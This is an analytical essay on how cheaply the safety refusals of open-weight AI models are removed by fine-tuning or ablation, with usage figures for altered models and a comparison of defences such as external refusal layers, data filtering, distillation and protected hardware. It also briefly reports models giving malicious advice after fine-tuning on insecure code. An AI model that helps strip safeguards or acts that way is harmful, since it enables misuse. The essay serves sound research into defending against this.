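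In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. But users without the skill can download a copy whose safeguards someone else has removed, if they can find one, and run it like any other model. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Websites that host models can take these copies down, which the 2026 safety report describes as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but anyone who has saved a copy can post it elsewhere.

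### What removal has cost

In 2023, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a Llama 2 chat model with 70 billion weights for less than $200 of computing, according to Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. Developing a leading model, by comparison, costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a Stanford estimate that hardware costs fall by about 30 per cent a year. At that rate, $200 of computing in 2023 would cost about $70 in 2026.

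Gomes also describes an even cheaper case, in which Qi and colleagues compromised a model's safeguards with ten examples for less than $0.20. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights OpenAI kept private, and the price was what OpenAI charged for a very small job on its commercial fine-tuning service. Qi and colleagues showed the same weakness in an open-weight Llama 2 model.

Gomes concludes from this that restricting the release of weights misses the underlying problem, since any model that customers can fine-tune has the same weakness. Toh and Jain agree that closed models are vulnerable, but they consider it important that a company running a fine-tuning service can detect attempts to remove safeguards and withdraw access. Gomes is right about the weakness in the network, but only a company that keeps the weights can refuse to run a fine-tuning job.

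All these figures leave out people's time, any failed attempts, and the work of collecting examples. Ten examples are easy to write by hand, but several thousand might not be, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether obtaining the data is a meaningful obstacle.

More recent estimates are just as low, even for models that researchers have tried to protect. In August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* estimated that current tamper-resistant training can be undone in minutes with dozens of examples. Casper and colleagues write that even if a model withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning, running those steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

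Researchers disagree about how much fine-tuning the best defences can withstand. According to Casper and colleagues, the researchers who develop a defence often report that it survives fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers test such defences, the best withstand only several hundred steps. Part of the gap may come from counting examples in one case and steps in the other. A step is one adjustment of the weights, usually made after processing several examples, so 300 steps of ten examples each would use 3,000 examples. The choice of tests also matters, because a defence that resists one kind of modification often fails against another, which its developers may not have tried.

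### Refusals weakened by accident

A business that fine-tunes a model for its own purposes can unintentionally weaken the model's refusals. For example, a hospital might train a chat model on several thousand medical notes so that it writes in the hospital's style. Every example shows the model doing what the user asked. Training adjusts the weights to fit those examples, and nothing in the process protects the earlier tendency to refuse. The hospital may notice that the notes have improved but not that the refusals have weakened.

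Hossain and colleagues measured how well-meant fine-tuning and deliberate removal of safeguards affect a model's replies to harmful requests. They scored replies from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing replies. A Llama 3 chat model with 8 billion weights averaged 0.35 after well-meant fine-tuning and 0.85 after deliberately harmful modification. Across the models they tested, well-meant fine-tuning raised the score with little loss of general ability.

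An ordinary business would probably see fewer harmful replies than those results show. For each type of fine-tuning, Hossain and colleagues tried many configurations and reported the one that produced the most harmful replies. A hospital, for example, would choose the configuration that wrote the best notes. Still, it could not rely on the original developer's safety tests, because the developer ran them on a model with different weights.

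### The evidence from 2026

For the 2026 safety report, Bengio and colleagues reviewed existing research, without running new experiments, and concluded that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Several recent reviews agree, but they are not independent. Bengio chaired the safety report and co-wrote the review led by Stephen Casper, who also contributed to the report. The experiments cited in these reviews come from many groups, which is a better reason to trust the conclusion than the agreement among the reviews.

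*TamperBench*, to which Casper also contributed, by contrast reports new experiments. A team led by the University of Waterloo in Canada and FAR.AI, a nonprofit AI security research group, tested 21 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights. They modified each model in nine ways, two of which were well-meant.

The team also checked whether the models were still useful by having each one answer 560 questions on general knowledge and reasoning before and after modification. In their main results, they counted a modification only if the score fell by no more than a tenth, so a model that started at 45 per cent had to keep at least 40.5 per cent. For every model, at least one modification within that limit led to a score above 0.74 on the harm scale. The models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no special protection reached between 0.86 and 0.90.

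Fewer than 21 separate safeguards failed. Some of the models were base models, which developers release after pretraining but before training them as assistants, so they had few refusals to remove. One of the chat models, from the French company Mistral, scored 0.64 before anybody modified it. Five others were versions of a single Llama model that different research groups had hardened against tampering.

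Those five are the most informative because their developers had tried to make them resist tampering. One group had simulated refusal-direction ablation during training so that the model would learn to withstand it. Hossain and colleagues still found an effective modification for each version. The most resistant version lowered the worst harm score by 0.12, but even before any tampering it answered only about 18 per cent of the general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with about 45 per cent for the original model.

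The University of Waterloo's press release about the study, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, describes the 21 as leading models. They are popular, but small enough to run on a single good graphics card. The researchers also tried a few modifications on two larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion weights. These reached 0.86 and 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for smaller models from the same families after the same type of modification. Larger size gave no protection in this limited test. The largest open-weight models are many times bigger still (DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, has 671 billion weights), and training one would need far more hardware.

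In May 2026, the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice published a test of Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights. *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes* (Curry, 2026) reports that they got past the safeguards in minutes with software made for the purpose. Both models then responded to requests for help with a biological weapon, for malware that steals card details and for fiction about the sexual abuse of children.

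The result is good evidence that someone with the right software can remove the safeguards quickly, but weaker evidence of what the models could then help people do. The text of the abuse stories is itself harmful, so a response is enough to show harm. A response about a biological weapon might be wrong or too vague to follow, and only an expert could tell. Malware is between the two, since someone could test whether it runs.

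### What the modified models can still do

Careless fine-tuning can badly damage a model's general ability. When Hossain and colleagues selected the modification with the highest harm score without considering general ability, one model's accuracy on the general-knowledge questions fell from 59 to 18 per cent. Such a model may agree to every harmful request but answer most of them poorly. A study that counts only refusals would record this as a complete success for the attacker.

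The limit of one-tenth deals with that problem, but it also means the result shows only that a useful modified version of each model exists, not that every attempt produces one. Hossain and colleagues found these versions by running dozens of trials for each kind of modification. Somebody who tried once might get a damaged model and would have to test it to find out. The whole process therefore takes more compute than a single run, though still little for models of this size.

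A model could score well on both the general-knowledge test and the harm score while giving confident, dangerous instructions that contain a serious mistake. The test covers broad academic subjects, and the harm score reflects how specific and convincing a reply is, not whether it is correct.

The harm score also combines how often the model still refuses with how good its answers are when it complies. After modification, the chat versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 generally scored lower than the base versions. They refused more often, and their answers to harmful requests were also worse. Llama 3's chat and base versions refused at similar rates, but the chat versions scored higher, apparently because they wrote better answers. Training a model as an assistant may therefore leave some resistance to tampering, or it may simply make the modified model more helpful to whoever modified it.

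Less is known about the side effects of refusal-direction ablation. Arditi and colleagues reported little change on most standard tests of ability, but lower scores on a test of truthfulness. *TamperBench* did not include ablation among the nine modifications it tested. It did include another method that leaves the weights unchanged, which had comparatively mild effects on models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

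Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. In the November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues describe models that gave malicious advice on unrelated topics after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code. Someone who fine-tunes a model for one harmful purpose may end up with a model that also misleads them.

The most direct evidence about dangerous ability comes from OpenAI, which fine-tuned its gpt-oss models for harmful purposes before releasing them in August 2025 and measured what they could do. It reported that the modified versions did not reach the level it classes as high capability. OpenAI was testing its own product, but it rightly measured how dangerous the model is once somebody has removed its refusals and tried to improve its harmful skills. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer has reported such a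 test before release.

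## Does it matter that one safeguard costs nothing to remove and the other very little?

The difference in cost hardly matters to anyone with the money and patience to run a large model, because running it costs far more than removing its refusals. It matters more for casual users, many of whom use a model as downloaded. An ordinary open-weight chat model comes with refusals, while a bare predictor has none. The chat model's advantage lasts until somebody publishes a copy with the trained-in safeguards removed.

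### The two safeguards side by side

In the table, the entries for the external refusal layer are inferences from the published design, and most of those for trained-in safeguards come from experiments on open-weight chat models. Two of the figures come from *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), which tested models on unsafe requests, such as those for election disinformation or instructions for committing crimes. Unaltered models complied with 19.2 per cent of the unsafe requests on average. Altered models complied with 74.1 per cent, according to 10a Labs' summary of the study in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026).

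| | External refusal layer | Trained-in safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Nothing (inferred) | Under a dollar to a few hundred dollars of computing (measured) |
| Skill | Enough to leave one step out of a program (inferred) | Some experience with training software, or none if an altered copy is available (reviewers' judgement) |
| Time | None (inferred) | Minutes of computing (measured); people's time is unknown |
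| Accuracy afterwards | Unchanged, because the weights are the same (inferred) | Often close to the original, but careless changes can ruin it (measured) |
| Completeness of removal | Complete, because the network has no refusals of its own (inferred) | Partial, with about 74 per cent of unsafe requests answered (measured) |
| What an ordinary downloader gets | The bare predictor, unless the developer bundles the layer and switches it on (inferred) | A model that answers about 19 per cent of unsafe requests (measured) |
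| Trace in the weights | None (inferred) | Usually a detectable change (inferred from how the methods work) |

The 74 per cent figure is an average over models that many people altered, some presumably with little care, so a skilled person could probably do better. It also measures only compliance, not whether the answers were useful.

### The case that the difference is negligible

Suppose someone spends $8,000 on the hardware and electricity to run a large model. If it is an open-weight chat model, removing its refusals costs another $200, about what Lermen and colleagues spent in 2023. Using a bare predictor of the same size avoids that expense, which saves about 2.4 per cent of the $8,200 total. Few people who can spend $8,000 will be deterred by another $200.

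Removal's percentage of the total cost matters less for small models. In 10a Labs' data, 41 per cent of the altered models have between 3 billion and 8 billion weights, a size that runs on a laptop or a home graphics card. Someone who already owns such a machine pays almost nothing to run the model, so removal could be most of the total cost. That total is still small, because altering a model of that size is likely to cost much less than $200.

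Most users of altered models pay nothing for removal, because somebody else has already done it. 10a Labs counted 3,471 original altered models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. It also found 8,164 repackaged versions, compressed to run on ordinary computers, or about 2.4 for each original. Only 24 per cent of the people and groups who altered models also repackaged them. A later user needs no training software and gets a file that is easier to run than the original. If one person spends $200 altering a model and 1,000 people use the result, removal costs an average of 20 cents per user.

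People publish many altered copies of popular models. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of altered versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss have appeared since its release in August 2025. Deleting them from one website has little effect. Hugging Face no longer carries an account that had published 936 repackaged versions, but 10a Labs says copies persist elsewhere.

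*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 altered models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. Fewer than 8 per cent had more than 10,000 downloads, so a small minority must account for a large share of the total. This uneven distribution does not weaken the argument, because a user needs only one working copy.

### The case that it matters

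Suppose 10,000 people download a model. A hundred of them would ask it for something harmful, but only ten of those would alter a model to get an answer. The bare predictor answers all 100, while a chat model that refuses by default answers only the ten who alter it. The other 90 give up, at least until an altered copy circulates. These numbers are invented, but they fit the judgement in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards.

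Real refusals are less reliable than that. If each of the 100 people made one request and Sokhansanj's rates applied, the unaltered model would answer about 17 of its 90 requests, and the altered models about 7 of their ten. The total would be roughly 25 harmful answers, compared with 100 from the bare predictor. If all 100 people later switched to an altered copy, they would get about 74. The trained-in safeguard's advantage would shrink from 75 fewer harmful answers to 26, which is the number of requests the altered models would still refuse.

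Much therefore depends on how long the altered copy takes to appear. The simpler version, in which refusals always work until someone removes them, shows this if the 100 people arrive one a day. If an altered copy appears after 20 days and everyone who arrives later uses it, the model gives 2 harmful answers in the first 20 days and 80 afterwards, or 82 in all. If the copy takes 50 days, the total is 55. A bare predictor has no such delay. In practice some people would never look for the altered copy, so the default would still prevent some harm after it appeared.

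10a Labs' figures suggest that convenience has a large effect on how many people use altered models. It found 1,643 programs on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, that use or recommend such models. The number of new programs rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise sped up in mid-2025, when a service that lets people install a model with a single command was maturing. About 43 per cent of the programs mention that service, while 14 per cent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Thirty per cent of the programs use or recommend one family of altered models, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to that family being available by default through the same service.

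The people who wrote these programs could have downloaded the files themselves, so a small convenience seems to have influenced even skilled users. This is only a correlation, though, and a language model classified the programs, but nobody checked a sample by hand.

Lack of skill also seems to have held people back more than lack of money did. People published about 89 newly altered models a month before software that automates removal appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month in the months that followed, though computing had not become four times cheaper. This supports the view that a default refusal used to deter people who could easily have afforded to remove it, but it also means that the default deters fewer of them now.

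### A layer that is on by default

The second example assumed that the developer published only the predictor's weights, but it could instead publish a package with the external refusal layer already running. Switching the layer off would take less effort than altering a chat model, so more people would do it, but probably not everyone. If 40 of the 100 did, the package would give 40 harmful answers, assuming the layer blocked everyone else's requests. The bare predictor gives 90 more harmful answers than the refusing chat model, and having the layer on by default would prevent 60 of them. If 80 people switched it off, it would prevent only 20.

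The developer has some influence over how many people remove the layer. More people will try it if there is a switch in the settings menu than if they have to edit the program. But somebody could publish a version of the surrounding program without the layer, just as people publish altered models. That file would be far smaller than an altered model and would work with the official weights.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, take a similar view of the guard models that developers release alongside chat models. They say that guard models are trivial to disable but still prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated users and give other developers a starting point for their own protections. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models and so has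 an interest in defending the practice. Casper and colleagues also consider such tools valuable, even though users can easily disable them. There seems to be no published count of how many people leave a guard model on.

A default safeguard most easily prevents accidental misuse. An engineer who plans to publish a list of weak embankments may not have considered who else will read it. If the layer withholds the predictor's answers, the engineer has a reason to reconsider and no particular wish to bypass the layer.

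An external layer also has an advantage when a business fine-tunes a model for its own use. Fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's refusals even when the business doesn't intend it to, but it would not delete a separate program. It could still make the layer less reliable, because the layer uses harm estimates from the fine-tuned network. The business would need to test those estimates again.

Harmless users can also lose patience with an optional refusal layer. If it withholds too many ordinary forecasts, they will switch it off and leave it off, and it then won't block the rare answer that it should. Refusals can frustrate users of chat models too. Of the programs in 10a Labs' data, 16 per cent process documents, which suggests that some people choose altered models for ordinary work. But chat model users have to find another copy to avoid refusals, whereas the predictor's users may only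 have to change a setting, so needless refusals would do more damage to the bundled layer.

### Whether removal leaves a trace

Anyone who has a model's original weights can detect that fine-tuning has changed a copy. The simplest test compares the two files' checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Different checksums show that the files differ but not why, because compressing a model or fine-tuning it for translation also changes the checksum. Finding out whether the refusals are gone requires testing the model on harmful requests.

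There are also techniques for tracing an altered model back to its original, and for hiding a mark in the weights that survives some changes. Tse and colleagues note that people can defeat both with some effort, but say the techniques make anonymous misuse harder and help investigators afterwards.

None of this would show that someone had run a predictor without its layer. Removing the layer doesn't change the weights, so their checksum would still match the developer's. Investigators could use a hidden mark to confirm which developer trained the network, but not whether the layer was running. Website moderators trying to remove unsafe copies would find no altered weights to delete, although they could look for versions of the surrounding program that omit the layer. Investigators who seized a computer might find such a program or a record of the queries.

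The answers would also be hard to trace. A developer can mark a chat model's text by building the model to favour certain words in a pattern that software can detect, though Tse and colleagues point out that users of open-weight models can remove such marks. A single probability such as 0.34 has hardly any room for a mark, and adjusting the number to carry one would make it less accurate.

Traces in altered weights are a small advantage. They help only if somebody examines the file, and nobody examines a copy on a private computer. Some methods also leave the stored weights unchanged. On public websites, many publishers advertise that they have altered a model, and 10a Labs found its candidates largely by searching the listings for telltale words. Checking the weights is most useful for finding altered models whose publishers don't disclose the change, and for investigating a known incident.

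### Which users the difference affects

The default matters most for casual users. Tse and colleagues assume that these users do not alter weights themselves but rely on published methods and software. The argument that removal takes almost no effort therefore does not apply to them until a usable altered copy exists and they have heard of it. They may not even need to run a model, since 10a Labs found 110 programs that mention a connection to the messaging service Telegram, where people can message an altered model like any other contact.

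A $200 bill will not stop a determined person, and a shared copy of an altered chat model removes most of the need for skill. That copy might still refuse some requests or have lost some of its ability. The predictor without its refusal layer would have neither fault, but its user would have to phrase every query as a statement, whereas the chat model writes out whole answers. For many purposes the chat model might be less work overall, even though its safeguard cost more to remove.

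For a well-resourced group, removing either safeguard takes too few resources to affect any decision. Tse and colleagues describe actors with expertise, data and computing comparable to a developer's, who could remove a model's refusals and also train it further for harmful purposes. The largest open-weight models need so much hardware and expertise that, according to the framework, the risk from them is concentrated among such groups. The limit on these groups is whether they can get the weights and run them. They might value leaving no trace, but they could also keep an altered model private.

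Evidence about who uses altered models is limited, and Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) describes it as anecdotal. Several accounts on X said they had used altered models to make pornography. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used one to research an attack with explosives, but this does not show that the model gave any real help.

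More is known about the production of synthetic child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes open-weight models as common in some forms of misuse. Both observations are about people who did misuse a model, so we can't tell from them how many people gave up when a model refused.

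Download counts don't give that number. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counts over 3 billion downloads of about 1,500 open models between November 2023 and March 2026, but one automated system can download the same model many times, and one downloaded copy can serve many people. 10a Labs classed a quarter of the programs it found as explicitly malicious. This is evidence of the developers' intent, but not of how many people used the programs or whether they worked.

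The second example depends on two proportions that nobody seems to have measured: the share of downloaders who would ask for something harmful, and the share of those who would give up after a refusal. Companies that offer hosted access could estimate the second from their records by counting the users who stop after a refusal and those who try to get round it. The result would be only a rough guide, because people who run a model on their own machines may be more persistent than hosted users.

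## Could the refusal be made inseparable from the predictor?

The refusal probably can't be made inseparable from the predictor by any method published so far. Training the predictor to refuse dangerous questions would break the rule meant to stop it from acquiring goals. A developer could instead train a different model, leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, or lock the weights inside special hardware. Bengio also has a plan for a future agent that would combine planning and harm checks in one network.

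### Why training may not reward a refusal

Bengio and colleagues state the requirement of consequence-invariance both in words and in mathematics. Under the verbal version, nothing in the training may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the effects of its answers, whether those effects are actual, predicted or hoped for. The rule also covers the choice among saved versions of the network. A developer who saved ten versions and kept the one whose forecasts had led to the fewest floods would break it.

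The rule forbids selecting for good effects as well as bad ones. For example, selecting for fewer floods would favour a predictor that exaggerates the risk, because towns build higher embankments when they expect worse floods.

The mathematical version involves swapping two futures wherever they appear. The two share the same past and are equally likely under the prior, like a fair coin landing heads and the same coin landing tails. Training has to treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart the same way. If it favours one, something other than the evidence must be influencing it, because the evidence is the same for both.

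Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where publishing a higher probability of "up" makes an upward move more likely. Reversing every direction turns each future into an equally likely mirror image. If a predictor that passes the test gives "up" a probability of 0.6 when the number is at 4, it must give 0.4 when the number is at −4. A predictor that steered the number towards 10 would favour "up" in both places and fail the test.

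A predictor could pass the test and still steer the number towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The strength of the protection also depends on how many such symmetries the predictor's queries can express, which the paper does not analyse.

A trained-in refusal would break the rule as stated in words. Suppose the developer penalises the predictor for giving an accurate probability to "The northern stretch will fail first" because the answer would help a saboteur. The penalty then depends on a predicted effect of the answer. The design leaves judgements about such effects to the scaffold and the external refusal layer. That layer is deliberately sensitive to consequences, but Bengio and colleagues see no contradiction because it applies an explicit safety criterion from outside the predictor.

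A trained-in refusal would also conflict with the training target. The training objective must be minimized only by the Bayesian posterior, and the predictor itself cannot answer "noprediction". If it refused by returning 0.5 when the posterior was 0.9, its answer would be wrong, and the objective would push it back towards 0.9.

### How strict is the conflict?

The main safety theorem formally requires only a limit on how far training multiplies the share of dangerous predictors, not consequence-invariance. But consequence-invariance is a large part of the case for expecting that multiplier to be small. A predictor trained to refuse might still be safe, but its developer would lose much of the argument that it is.

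A refusal based on subject matter might even satisfy the mathematical version. The swaps don't affect any statement that the past already settles, such as which clay the builders of an embankment used in 1950. A developer could penalise confident answers about a fixed list of such statements, and the penalty would be the same for a predictor and its swapped counterpart. The version in words arguably still forbids this, because somebody drew up the list by predicting harm. Bengio and colleagues say that the exact relationship between the two versions needs more work, and that they may eventually want to relax the mathematical one. Even then, the refusal would conflict with the training target, because the predictor would have to give wrong probabilities for every statement on the list.

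The developer could avoid wrong probabilities by adding a second output, a warning flag beside the number. The predictor would stay accurate, but a weight holder could ignore the flag and read the number. The basic difficulty with building a refusal into an honest predictor is that the refusal is easy to ignore unless it replaces the probability, and replacing it makes the predictor inaccurate.

Inaccurate predictions would also make the refusal layer less reliable, because it gets its harm estimates from the same network. A predictor that has learned to give uninformative answers about embankment failure may do the same when the scaffold queries it about whether releasing an answer would lead to sabotage. The developer could train the predictor to refuse users but answer the scaffold, but a weight holder could then get answers by phrasing queries the way the scaffold does.

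Some early prototypes may start out with refusals. Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an existing language model as an experiment, although the formal design does not begin from one. If that model were a chat model, it would already have trained-in safeguards. Training it towards the posterior would then work against them, because a refusal is never the most accurate probability. Nobody has reported how much of the original safeguards would remain.

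### Imitating the guarded predictor

A developer could leave the original predictor unchanged and train a second network, usually called the student, on the outputs of the guarded predictor. This technique is called distillation. The developer would submit many queries to the guarded predictor and record each result, whether a probability or "noprediction". The student would learn to reproduce both kinds of result. The developer would then release the student and keep the original private.

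A student model trained on the predictor's answers and the layer's refusals would need no separate layer, because its refusals would be in its weights. It would also never see the probabilities that the layer withheld. If the layer withheld 20,000 answers out of a million, the student would learn from 980,000 probabilities and 20,000 refusals. Its refusals might therefore be harder to undo than a chat model's, because a chat model usually acquires dangerous knowledge before it learns to refuse.

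A little evidence for this comes from language models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof of concept in which Lee and colleagues suppressed a capability by distillation on filtered data. Lee and colleagues used models with at most 500 million weights and tested their resistance to no more than 500 steps of fine-tuning.

The student could still infer some of what the layer withheld. If it has learned accurate probabilities for the height, age and soil of every stretch of an embankment, it may be able to infer which stretch is weakest, even though it was trained only to answer "noprediction" to that question. A weight holder who removed the refusal by fine-tuning could then get the inferred answer.

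The safety theorem would not cover the student, because the student is trained to match the guarded predictor's behaviour rather than the Bayesian posterior. The training would also reward the student for refusing wherever the layer had predicted harm. Arguably, this would not reward the student for the consequences of its answers, since it would be copying a fixed record that nobody adjusts according to what those answers do. But the Scientist AI proposal began as an alternative to training networks by imitation, and showing that a copy of an honest system is also honest would require a new argument.

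The copy would also be harder to adjust, because the definition of harm and the threshold α would become part of its weights and changing either would require more training. If the copy were trained on single queries, it would not have learned to take earlier releases into account, which the external layer can do.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Another approach is to stop the network from learning dangerous material. Someone holding the weights would then gain much less by removing the refusal, because the network would lack the dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025 by researchers from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tests this idea in detail on language models.

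O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on the full text and others on text without the documents that seemed to cover biology relevant to weapons.

The filter first searched each document for listed terms. About 91.6 per cent of the documents in the main training stage contained too few to be flagged. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, including many that were harmless. A less strict version used a small classifier to re-examine flagged documents in the final training stage, which reduced the share discarded there from 9.4 to 5.0 per cent. The classifier used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training the model.

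The team tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to dangerous work but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the public version of this test, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among the four options. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model judged each answer separately. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores in unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

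The team then fine-tuned the models on text about the missing subject. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid one of those defences.

Measuring resistance in training steps can make an attack seem more expensive than it is. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two graphics cards, or about $100 at an assumed $3 an hour per card. Collecting 300 million tokens of specialist text would be harder for someone who holds the weights.

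The filtered models could still use dangerous information in their prompts, and did well when O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer along with the question. Combining filtering with a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing of a chosen subject helped, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. The team points out that anyone who can find such documents could also read them without a model. That limits the extra help the model gives, although a good model might explain a document the reader could not follow.

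Later findings are mixed. Casper and colleagues, whose review has the same two leading authors as *Deep Ignorance*, conclude that filtering can build durable safeguards when it covers a whole field of science or engineering. It seems to work less well for narrow scientific topics and for tendencies such as toxic language. Wallace and colleagues found one form of filtering ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers often publish too little about their filters for anyone to explain the difference.

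Casper and colleagues also say it is unclear whether larger models, which may learn more from each example, need stricter filters. No one knows how often a dangerous ability can emerge from harmless documents, either. In the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues call filtering promising but say it is hard to be sure of removing every harmful document from large training datasets. They add that some abilities are too useful to leave out, such as writing good code, which can help both companies and hackers.

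### What ignorance would cost a Scientist AI

Filtering training data might keep hazardous knowledge out of a Scientist AI predictor less reliably than out of a language model. The predictor is trained to infer unstated facts that would explain the documents in its training data. If the developer removes documents about a hazard but keeps those on related subjects, a good predictor may reconstruct part of what is missing. This is an inference from the design, and nobody has tested it.

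Filtering would also strain the safety argument. The rule against rewarding consequences applies to the training objective and the choice among saved versions, so selecting documents does not clearly break it. But Bengio and colleagues also assume that the data become steadily more informative about the world, and that nobody has adversarially chosen them to give the deployed predictor a particular effect. A filter for dangerous biology is designed specifically to change what the deployed predictor can do, even though the intent is not hostile.

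The harm estimates are a bigger problem. Suppose an unfiltered predictor estimates that releasing an answer would raise the probability of sabotage from 0.0010 to 0.0015. With α at 0.2, the layer would withhold the answer, as in the earlier table. A predictor trained without text about embankment failures might estimate a rise to only 0.0011, so the layer would release it.

This error does less damage when the predictor is checking its own answers. A predictor that lacks information about how embankments fail can give a saboteur little help. If the saboteur supplies an engineering report as context, the answer may become dangerous, but the scaffold can include the same report in its queries about harm, which should improve the harm estimates too.

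There is no such compensation when the predictor monitors another company's AI. The other system may have detailed knowledge of embankments, and a monitor without it could pass a set of instructions because it failed to detect the danger. The training reserved for questions about harm would not help much if the data lacked the relevant evidence.

A developer could get around this by training two predictors, releasing a filtered one and keeping an unfiltered one on its own machines to estimate harm. The unfiltered predictor, which can model the hazards, would check the filtered predictor's answers to hosted users. Anyone who downloaded the weights would get only the filtered predictor.

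O'Brien and colleagues suggest a related arrangement for hosted language models, in which the operator gives trusted users' sessions access to a separate store of sensitive knowledge. The operator of a hosted Scientist AI could do the same for an engineer whose identity it had checked, by adding the relevant documents to the context of each query.

This looks like the most useful of the approaches for a public release, because the released copy would not depend on a refusal. It would be expensive, since the developer would have to train the filtered predictor from scratch. Bengio and his co-authors would also have to restate their theorem, which assumes that the predictor checks itself.

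The two-predictor arrangement also fits poorly with LawZero's plan for other companies to use its monitor. The monitor would have to be the unfiltered predictor, so companies that ran it on their own machines would hold the more dangerous of the two sets of weights.

### Running the weights only inside protected hardware

Special hardware could tie the refusal layer to the predictor without changing how the predictor is trained. Some processors can keep a program and its data encrypted everywhere except inside the chip, and can produce a signed report of which program they are running. The developer would distribute the weights only in encrypted form. When a customer started the system, the developer's server would check the report and send the decryption key only if the program was the approved scaffold with the refusal layer included.

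Consequence-invariance is no obstacle here, because the network is the same one the developer would host. A customer with only the encrypted file has no usable copy of the weights, so they are in much the same position as someone using the hosted model.

The method works only if the chip's owner can't extract the secret keys inside it. In 2025, academic researchers extracted such keys from protected Intel and AMD server processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the machines, which customers would have if they ran the predictor on their own hardware. The method also fails if a flaw in the approved program lets the weights out, or if an unencrypted copy leaks from anywhere else. The developer trains the network before distributing it, so unencrypted weights may exist on many of its machines and in its backups.

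If one unencrypted copy leaks, anyone who obtains it can run the predictor without the refusal layer, because the predictor's calculations are ordinary arithmetic that gives essentially the same results on an unprotected computer. The developer can stop issuing keys, but the leaked copy works without one. Protected hardware can make leaks less likely, which would be valuable when licensing the predictor to companies, but it cannot restore the refusal layer to a copy that has already leaked.

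Protected hardware is also a poor fit for open-weight release. Anyone could download an encrypted file, but it would not let researchers inspect or adapt the weights, two of the main reasons for publishing them.

### One network for planning and checking

After the monitor, Bengio hopes to build an agent on the same principles. He told 80,000 Hours that a single neural network would serve as both the policy, which chooses the agent's actions, and the check of those actions for harm. The network would answer questions about the probability of actions for the policy and questions about the probability of harm for the check.

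Training the policy and the check together is meant to keep the policy from exploiting mistakes in the check, not to restrain someone who holds the weights. The developer would limit how hard training pushes the policy where the network's own uncertainty estimates suggest the check is unreliable.

Some of this restraint might remain once someone held the weights, depending on how the network learned it. If the policy had learned to avoid harmful actions, it might still avoid some of them after the holder deleted the check from the surrounding program, though fine-tuning might remove this trained-in safeguard as it removes a chatbot's refusals. If the network kept questions about achieving goals separate from questions about harm, the holder could ask only the first kind. Bengio's description seems closer to the second possibility but is not detailed enough to settle it.

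Bengio says the same kind of mathematics can provide guarantees for the agent. But in the formal paper, he and his colleagues leave agents to future work, and warn that training the predictor on feedback from its own actions would bring back the pressures the design is meant to exclude. Even a successful proof about the developer's training would not cover further training by someone who holds the weights. Researchers would need a jointly trained model to test how much restraint survives that further training, and LawZero has not published one.

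## What follows for hosting, testing and releasing such a predictor?

An external refusal layer is useful while the developer keeps the weights, because users of a hosted service cannot remove it. Some AI companies already control access to their strongest models with safeguards of this kind. Anyone deciding whether to release the weights, or planning for their theft, needs to know what the predictor can do without the layer, because the new holders could run it that way.

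### One model under two sets of safeguards

In September 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5.1 is open to the public and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those fields, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted.

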